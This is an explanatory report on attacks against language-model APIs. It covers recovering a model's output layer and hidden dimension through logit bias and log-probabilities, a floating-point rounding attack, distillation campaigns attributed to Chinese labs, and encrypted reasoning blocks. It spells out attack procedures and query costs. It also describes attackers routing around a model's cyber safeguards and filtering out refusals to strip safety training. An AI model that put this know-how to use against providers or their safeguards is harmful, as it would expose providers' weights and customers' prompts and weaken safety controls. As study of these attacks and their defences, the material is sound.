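Returning less information slows the attack but doesn't stop it. If the endpoint returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1 or 0, the client can't make a hidden token the top one, but lowering that token's bias raises the probabilities of the others. In the three-token example, a bias of −1 on the last token raises the top log-probability from −0.408 to −0.349, which implies that the last token's original probability was 0.09. The rise is often tiny, so this version of the attack is much less precise.

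If the endpoint returns no log-probabilities, the client can raise a token's bias until the model selects it. The minimum bias needed equals the gap between the token's logit and the top one, and the client can find it by bisection. Testing several tokens in the same query reduces the number of queries needed. The best text-only method in the 2024 paper needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for an endpoint that returns five log-probabilities. Its precision was only a little lower, at 18 bits compared with 23.

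The low rank of the logits also makes later responses easier to recover. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the leak independently and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They note that an attacker who has collected h full responses can work out any further response from about h of its entries. In the four-token toy example, two logits are enough to calculate the other two. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, they estimate that this reduces the number of calls needed for each new response from 20,000 to 800. The attacker could also publish the collected responses so that others would not need to collect their own.

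In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use the shortcut to recover hidden prompts. About h + 1 log-probabilities determine the internal vector up to an unknown linear map, and they trained a model to reconstruct prompts from a series of such vectors. On one set of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 60% word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The log-probabilities that expose the provider's weights can therefore also expose a customer's prompt.

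### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of the models it was serving on 1 January 2024. They used the method that reads four new tokens per query, and had the model generate several tokens in each response to get more logits for the same money.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the output layer | Error per entry |
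|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) | Not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 dimensions, and they did not extract the output layers of the other three models, to keep the weights secure. The attacks cost little money but required many queries. Finding the dimension of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, and extracting the full layer would have taken up to 400 million.

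Finlayson and colleagues attacked a version of gpt-3.5-turbo without such help. They collected nearly 6,000 full responses and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose a power of two and any corrupted responses would inflate the count. About 500 corrupted responses would explain the difference.

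The guess that the dimension is a power of two is weaker than the measurement. Other models have dimensions that aren't powers of two, including OpenAI's babbage-002, at 1,536, and two of the four original Llama models, at 5,120 and 6,656. The number 4,608, which is 36 × 128, lies inside the measured range and would be an ordinary choice. OpenAI keeps its figure secret, so outsiders can't confirm the dimension. The paper's estimate that the model had about 7 billion active parameters depends on the guess.

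Carlini and colleagues describe several ways to block the attack or make it more expensive, without specifying which ones Google and OpenAI adopted:

- A provider can remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. This blocks the attack, but customers use logit bias to control the form of an answer.
- A provider can refuse any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack costs about ten times as much when the client can't have both. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt itself.
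- A provider can add random noise to the logits, which also makes them less useful to honest customers.
- A provider can disguise the dimension by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of the text-only method. They argued that this was weak protection because, once someone has done the initial collection, an attacker has to measure only about h tokens per response instead of the whole vocabulary. For a model of the size in their example, each response would still take tens of thousands of calls without log-probabilities, compared with 800 with them.

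### Which endpoints still return the numbers

By late 2026, the most capable models from the largest providers mostly did not return log-probabilities, but many cheaper and older models still did.

OpenAI's interface offers the most mixed access to logit bias and log-probabilities. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's older chat interface, still documents a logit bias between −100 and 100 and up to 20 log-probabilities per token, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log-probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't switch reasoning off, so log-probabilities are ruled out for both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning, and the restriction doesn't apply when they do. The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove,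 so a tester would have to check whether each model supports it.

The documentation doesn't always match what an endpoint does. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers compared results across the GPT-5 series. One found that GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for the same request. Another later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. A leak can therefore close or reopen from one month to the next without an announcement.

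Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores logit bias and both log-probability settings.

Google, by contrast, made log-probabilities available and then seems to have withdrawn them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, more than a year after Google had closed the earlier leak. One customer later posted an error message under the title *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* and reported that the feature had worked until that day. Another, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities. These customer reports concern models older than Gemini 4, and they don't establish whether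 Google acted for security reasons.

Smaller providers may be more permissive. The request format published by Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, includes both logit bias and log-probabilities. However, an interface can accept a setting that has no effect, as Anthropic's example shows, so someone would need to test these fields to confirm that they work.

### The shift that probabilities hide

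Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. The methods described so far can therefore recover only the differences between logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding errors reveal the added number, even when the endpoint returns only the chosen token.

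The usual 32-bit number format, binary32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring representable numbers therefore doubles at every power of two, for example from about 0.0000019 just below 32 to about 0.0000038 just above it. An attacker can use a bias to push two logits up to such a boundary and see how the sums round.

In their example, token A has a bias of 2 and token B has a bias of 4 + 3/2²¹, or about 4.0000014. The model always picks the token with the highest total, and picks A if they tie.

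| | Logits 30 and 28 | Logits 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| A plus its bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| B plus its bias, before rounding | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Gap between neighbouring numbers | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 |
| B plus its bias, after rounding | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Token the model picks | A, on the tie | B |

With exact arithmetic, B would win in both cases. The excess of 0.0000014 is less than half the gap in the first case, so it rounds down to zero, but it is more than half the gap in the second, so it rounds up. A single query can therefore distinguish these two sets of logits, even though they give identical probabilities.

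Chen and Gong use such queries to build a full recovery attack. The attacker uses two queries to pick a pair of tokens, up to 23 to find the difference between their logits by bisection, and three to determine which token wins ties. Finding where the higher logit lies below the boundary takes at most 24 more. The attack therefore needs at most 52 queries for positive logits and slightly fewer for negative ones. It needs far fewer for models that store logits in the coarser BF16 format, because there are fewer possible values to choose between. Once the attacker knows one logit exactly, they can calculate all the others from the differences.

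The bound of 52 holds only if the logits stay exactly the same from query to query, the server adds each bias in a single rounded step and always selects the highest total, and the attacker knows roughly where the logits lie. Across 11 open models, the basic method recovered all 504 pairs within the assumed range. It failed on all 200 pairs outside that range, and in 103 cases it returned a wrong answer instead of no answer.

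A more cautious version searches several ranges, checks each candidate and tries another pair of tokens if the checks fail. The researchers ran it against three widely used serving engines, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, each hosting the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. It succeeded on all 128 test prompts on each engine, averaging about 119 calls per prompt.

With the missing number, an attacker can recover the rest of the output layer. Differences between logits give W with its average row subtracted, up to the unknown G, and the exact logits let the attacker add that row back. Chen and Gong recovered the complete output layer of TinyStories-260K, a very small story-writing model, this way, obtaining all 512 × 64 entries from chosen tokens alone. The typical error per entry was 0.189 without the average row and about a millionth with it.

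The extra information is of little use to someone copying the model. The average row contains only 64 of the 32,768 entries, and it never affects the probabilities, so a copy without it behaves the same under ordinary sampling. Finding the exact logits took under 2% of the queries, and the rest were used to find the differences, which earlier attacks already recovered. The result matters more to defenders, who might otherwise assume that queries can't distinguish two models with the same probabilities.

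Chen and Gong ran all their experiments on their own servers, and a commercial endpoint would be harder to attack. When they changed the number of requests that the server processed together, the logits of two small models shifted by a few rounding steps, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs came out different. A busy provider's batches change constantly, so the logits would keep shifting during an attack. Averaging repeated queries does not solve this, because there is no longer a single correct value for the average to approach.

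The fix is to subtract the highest logit from all of them before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example become 0 and −2, so no later query can separate them. Many systems already subtract the maximum when they compute the softmax, but they do this after adding the bias, when rounding has already introduced differences. In a test with artificially shifted logits, the original code gave different answers for shifted copies in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting before the bias removed all 2,578 differences, while subtracting afterwards removed none.

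The change barely affects customers. It altered none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, though it did alter some choices where the biased totals had been tied. It does not close the older leak, because a client can still measure the differences between logits. Engineers who adopt it will need to retest it whenever the order of the sampling steps changes. Some penalties for repeated words depend on the actual size of a logit, so their effect depends on whether the subtraction happens before or after them.

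### How much of the model this is

The output layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, it has about 1.05 billion entries, or 1.5% of a model with 70 billion parameters. The share is larger in small models, such as TinyStories-260K, where it is roughly an eighth.

To recover the larger model's output layer, the attacker needs a logit for every token on at least 8,192 prompts, which is again about 1.05 billion numbers. At the rates reported in 2024, this takes about 260 million queries if the endpoint returns five log-probabilities, and nearly 4 billion if it returns only text. Methods that get several tokens out of each query would reduce the first figure. Recovering only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries, around 17 million with five log-probabilities, because the attacker can ignore most of the vocabulary.

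This method does not recover the other 98.5% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before the output layer, because the calculations there are not linear. They found no immediate practical use for a stolen output layer, though it might help with other attacks. An attacker who watches whether the layer changes could also learn how a provider customises a model.

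The dimension may be more useful to know than the output layer, since wider models usually have more parameters. But width is only a loose guide to parameter count, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and can have far more parameters than their width suggests. A competitor who knew the dimension would learn something about the provider's design choices and costs, but almost nothing about how to reproduce the model's abilities.

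### Timing, caching and token counts

Measurements on OpenAI's API have revealed some details of how the company runs its models, but not the models' dimensions. Carlini and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens to every query. The tokens come from how the service wraps a prompt, and they mattered to the researchers mainly because they raised the cost of the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues noticed that identical requests to OpenAI's API sometimes returned different log-probabilities. The API seemed to choose at random from a small set of fixed results, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. The gap between the top two log-probabilities identified which version had produced each response, so they could sort the responses and analyse each version separately. This variation made their attack several times more expensive, but it also revealed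 something about the provider's infrastructure.

Response sizes are a risk mainly to customers. When a model streams its answer in pieces, their sizes can reveal something about the text even if the connection is encrypted. OpenAI adds random characters to the pieces by default to even out their sizes, and says customers can turn this off if they trust the network between them and the API. The padding is meant to hinder someone watching the connection, and doesn't restrict a client, who receives the answer anyway.

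Prompt caching creates a possible timing signal. OpenAI keeps the processed beginning of a prompt for at least 30 minutes on its recent models for reuse in later requests. A faster reply would suggest that the server had already processed the same opening, which would reveal something about recent traffic and the caching policy. To infer the number or width of a model's layers from timing, an attacker would also have to separate the model's computing time from network delays, queues and the effects of other customers' requests.

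## Training a copy on the endpoint's answers

An attacker who only wants a model that writes good code can train a student on the original model's answers, without needing its weights. Any endpoint that returns text allows this, so a provider can't prevent it by removing log-probabilities and logit bias.

### From prompts to a trained student

The attacker usually starts with a student that can already read and write, often an open-weight model, and tries to add the teacher's skill at some kind of work. The procedure is a loop:

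1. Choose prompts that call for the skill.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers.
3. Discard wrong answers, repetitions and refusals, and tidy up the rest.
4. Train the student to make the remaining answers more likely.
5. Test the student on new problems and compare it with the teacher.
6. Collect more answers where the student is still weak, and train again.

The third step can take more queries than the second. An attacker can check a program by running it, but an essay or a piece of reasoning needs a judge, and the best one available is often the teacher. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) captured reasoning from Anthropic's model Claude and then sent it back to Claude for cleaning. The report attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and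 says most of them were for cleaning. The number of exchanges can therefore be much larger than the number of finished training examples.

Xiaomi, a phone maker that also trains models, had Claude clean up long conversations and rebuild the programming environments where they took place. It also had Claude write both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

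The fourth step is ordinary language-model training, with the teacher's words in place of human ones. Let x be a prompt, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q the probability that the student gives each token. The loss for the whole sequence is

L_text = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where the vertical bar means "given". If the answer has two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total over all the stored answers, which makes the teacher's text as likely as possible.

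An older form of distillation uses all of the teacher's probabilities, p, at each position:

L_full = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) · ln q(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that at one position the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Under either loss, a training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. The targets are the teacher's probabilities when the student trains on full probabilities, but when it trains on text, the target is 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for the others.

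| What the student learns from | Push on token 1 | Push on token 2 | Push on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text containing token 1 (66.5% of samples) | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Text containing token 2 (24.5%) | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Text containing token 3 (9.0%) | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| All three probabilities | +0.165 | −0.155 | −0.010 |

The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by how often each occurs, so training on text eventually teaches the student the same thing, but with more noise. One sample in eleven pushes the student hard towards token 3, which it already rates too highly. To measure the 0.245 to within about 0.02, an attacker would need around 460 samples from the teacher at that point. In practice, attackers send many different prompts and let the student average over similar situations. But if the endpoint always picks the most likely token, the text doesn't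 show how likely the other tokens were.

The full-probability method is impossible through an endpoint that returns only text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is true of APIs in general, because they do not expose the right information. But an endpoint that returns the top 20 log-probabilities allows a partial version of the method, since those tokens usually account for most of the probability. Text is more practical for the attacker when the two models split words differently, because comparing probabilities token by token is then awkward, whereas any student can be trained on the teacher's text.

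### Choosing what to ask

The simplest queries come from text the attacker already has. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues tested how closely this text must resemble the inputs the teacher normally receives. They copied systems built on BERT, an early language model, without any of the original training data. One set of queries came from Wikipedia and another was random sequences of words.

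| Task | Queries | Original's score | Copy trained on Wikipedia queries | Copy trained on random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |

The first two rows give percentage accuracy, and the third scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The most expensive of these attacks would have cost under $400. Hiding the probabilities made little difference. On film reviews, a copy trained on labels alone scored 91.3. Random words would be much less useful against a current language model, because its valuable skills appear only when the prompt contains a real problem.

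Attackers who want a particular skill therefore write templates. A template fixes the model's role and the kind of answer it should give, and software fills in a different problem each time. Anthropic's February disclosure gives an example that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single prompt like this looks harmless, but Anthropic says it saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

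Real customers' requests are another source, and they have the advantage of matching the work the student will later do. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. It says DeepSeek did much the same with selected requests from programmers' tools.

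Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model and later replayed their sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract sessions worth replaying. The evidence is mostly timing, as most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending.

In active selection, the attacker uses the current copy to decide what to ask next. Pal, Gupta and colleagues tried this on classifiers in *ActiveThief* (2020). They picked inputs the copy was unsure about, or inputs unlike any they had already sent, and needed as little as 10% to 30% of a pool of public data. An attacker can do the same with a language model by testing the copy on each subject and using the remaining queries on the subjects where it does worst.

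Attackers also choose which model to use as a teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Zhipu wanted help with hacking challenges built from public vulnerability data, and first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

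### The teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own answers instead of imitating the teacher's, and training rewards the better ones. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from checking the result. A legal memo or a design decision requires a judgment of quality, which an attacker can get from the teacher.

Suppose the student writes four answers to one prompt and the teacher scores them 8, 6, 5 and 1 out of ten. The average is 5, so the answers are +3, +1, 0 and −4 relative to it. Training raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last, in proportion to these numbers. The student learns to judge answers as the teacher does, including answers the teacher would never have written, even though its training data contains none of the teacher's sentences.

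Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way, with tasks that asked it to grade answers against a rubric. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was running live reinforcement learning through such a scattered set of accounts. DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to, because an attacker can collect the grades once, train a separate reward model to predict them, and then use that model as often as required without querying the teacher again.

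A mark out of ten carries at most about 3.3 bits of information, so attackers ask for more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes prompts that make a model explain in full how it assesses work, including how it spots errors and weighs one fault against another. Other prompts ask it to criticise and improve a piece of reasoning. A third approach trains another model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's.

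The September report shows grading mixed in with other work in the pipeline. Zhipu had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks and solutions, and build the tests. In the hacking campaign, Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other American model's answers, so neither provider could have seen the whole operation from its own traffic. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a student model trains. Defences that shorten or disguise the teacher's reasoning would do little against this kind of use, because a grade or a working test environment is useful without that reasoning.

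### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen cards.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
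| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, but they cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which company copied most. Anthropic gave no counts for the two other companies it accused in September. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A company that buys transcripts sends no queries, so it doesn't show up in the provider's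 traffic. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, and infers that the purpose was to harvest the exchanges of the proxy's users.

Anthropic inferred who ran each campaign and why from the requests, accounts, payment details and network addresses it observed. In February it said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. These are reasonable grounds for naming someone, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take its "high confidence" on trust. It also published no token counts and no measurement of how much any student model improved.

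Some of the September claims go beyond what API traffic would normally reveal. For example, Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen model. The companies may have revealed such details through their use of Claude, since Alibaba used it to help build its model-development infrastructure and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. But Anthropic doesn't say what evidence it has for the Qwen claim.

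The counts are hard to interpret. Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. Three months later, Anthropic gave a figure for May to July that was more than five times as high. Either the traffic grew very quickly or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba, and Anthropic has not said which. Proxy services complicate the attribution because many people share them. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists all pay for them, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic found DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

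Google's disclosure is smaller and more guarded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", but it does not say how much reasoning was exposed or name who was responsible. Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and says it saw no direct attacks on its frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

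On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

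The advisory lists the American models each company used and what it used them for, but some details about DeepSeek are questionable. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and listed Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targets. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four existed. Only the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed, although the newer ones could have helped with later updates. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate the data's value.

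The allegation about Moonshot's newest model is also hard to confirm. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies repeated the charge in September and said the data went into training Kimi K3. But when Anthropic described Moonshot's relayed traffic that month, it said the vast majority went to Opus, and the only campaign against Fable it described was Zhipu's. Anthropic may have shared evidence with the government that it has not published.

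The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that they offered this as an inference and presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything.

OpenAI's September account of a campaign against its models concerns hidden reasoning and adds a fourth accuser.

### Responses from the accused

The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the accusation in June for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The article relied on Tian Feng, who called distillation widely used and accused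 Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Tian formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The Chinese government has replied more fully. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the first direct response to the Moonshot accusation. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that after the September advisory the ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Neither reply addresses the accounts or the relayed customer requests.

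Some American companies object to the campaign against distillation too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that asked policymakers to distinguish legitimate methods from unauthorised data collection. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who train models and several of the others release or host open models. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, also quotes a Chinese intellectual-property specialist who thinks American laboratories have lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

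### How much of the progress does copying explain?

In response to Anthropic's February post, Lambert argued that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of what a student model gains. Researchers have often found that data from a strong teacher makes a student worse because it interacts badly with the rest of the training data, and working out how to use it is a research problem. He considered the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek barely enough for a serious experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

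He took the other two companies' traffic more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but still doubted that it was crucial.

The September figures weaken the part of Lambert's argument that rests on small numbers. DeepSeek's traffic over 14 days in July was about 80 times the earlier total. By Lambert's token estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is far more than anyone needs for this stage of training, which suggests that the estimate is too high for this traffic or that much of the traffic was cleaning, grading and engineering work. A coding agent also resends most of its earlier conversation with every request, so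 the same text may be counted dozens of times. This seems to strengthen Lambert's main point that volume and benefit are different things.

Lambert's second argument is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which requires the student to generate enormous numbers of its own attempts. These attempts use most of the compute, and another model's text can't replace them. A company that lacks the chips and engineering to run this stage won't reach the frontier by collecting transcripts, and Lambert considers the Chinese laboratories very good at it. The argument is convincing about text but less convincing about judgement. If the teacher also supplies the tasks, tests and grades, the attacker must still generate the student's attempts but gets much of what makes them instructive from the teacher.

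The case for a large effect is mostly indirect. Just Security argues that the disclosures show China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. CNAS worries that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation they distil, just as AI begins to speed up AI research. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is the most relevant evidence so far, but Anthropic released no figures, student models or training details. It also has a policy reason to stress the effect, since it argues that if distillation is overlooked, rapid Chinese progress looks like proof that chip export controls do not work.

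Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several independent researchers found no proof that Kimi K3 was distilled from another model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Such innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model.

According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. If so, at least one well-informed person thought copying was very valuable. Comparing ByteDance's models with its competitors' would be only a rough test of the ban's effect, because the companies also differ in money, data and staff.

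An experiment that put the same student through the same later training, with and without the teacher's data, would settle the question. The accused companies could run it, and so could Anthropic. The public evidence supports only the more limited conclusion that the companies probably gained useful skills and saved time in the areas they targeted. Lambert adds that they may have been buying computing power as much as expertise, since a laboratory with money but too few chips can have an API generate its training data. He notes that open-model developers in the United States also rely heavily on synthetic data.

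### What the copy lacks

A student trained on answers has its own architecture and weights, and nothing in the process makes them resemble the teacher's. If the student didn't learn an obscure fact in its original training, it will learn it only if the transcripts contain it. Outside the subjects the attacker asked about, the student may behave quite differently from the teacher. However, Anthropic reports, again without figures, that gains in reasoning carry over to subjects the exchanges barely mention, including biology and hacking.

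Distillation has another weakness on long tasks. During training, the student continues from the teacher's previous steps, which are mostly correct, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes a wrong move on 1% of steps, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a wrong move, it may be in a situation that the teacher's transcripts never covered, and it has had little practice at recovering. Reinforcement learning after distillation can supply that practice.

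The student also picks up little, if any, of the teacher's safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An attacker who filters out refusals in the third step of the loop removes the examples that could have taught the student to refuse. The attacker can then replace the teacher's values with others. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

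Finally, a copy remains usable after the provider cuts off access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Kratsios as telling foreign developers to have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations", because providers are getting better at stopping distillation. But a student that has already finished training keeps its skills, and its developer can go on improving it. The developer does lose the next teacher's answers and a grader stronger than its own model.

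## Recovering reasoning that the provider hides

A finished answer leaves out most of the work behind it. Panfilov and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. The visible answer is one line, which gives the factorisation 1,627 × 5,003 and the largest prime factor, 5,003. In the hidden trace, the model tests small primes such as 3, 7 and 11, gets to 1,627, and confirms that 5,003 is prime. A student model trained on the trace practises a method that works on other numbers, instead of just learning a fact about this one.

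Traces also help with problems that the student can't yet solve. Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward, so it doesn't help a student that never succeeds. Training on the teacher's traces can make a correct approach likely enough for the student to start finding it.

Anthropic has measured part of the benefit of training on full reasoning traces instead of summaries. According to 许 (Xu), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems reflects the detail that summaries omit. An attacker may be able to recover some of it by training another model to rebuild traces from summaries.

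### Why the client holds the reasoning

A coding agent may stop dozens of times during a task to open a file or run a test, and each result reaches the model in a new request. If that request didn't include the model's earlier reasoning, the model would have to redo it. The provider could store the reasoning between requests, but this costs money and complicates the service, and some customers use modes in which the provider keeps no data. Reasoning blocks avoid both problems because the client stores them.

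The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with a secret key that only the provider holds. The encryption scrambles the text so that the client can't read it, and attaches a tag, a short code calculated from the key and the block's contents. When the client sends the block back, the server recalculates the tag. If the client has changed even one character, the tags don't match and the server rejects the block. The client can't make a valid tag for the changed block without the key.

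No provider had published the details of its scheme by July 2026, so outsiders inferred them from the blocks' behaviour. The blocks get longer when the model generates more reasoning, and tampering with the encrypted part produces an error.

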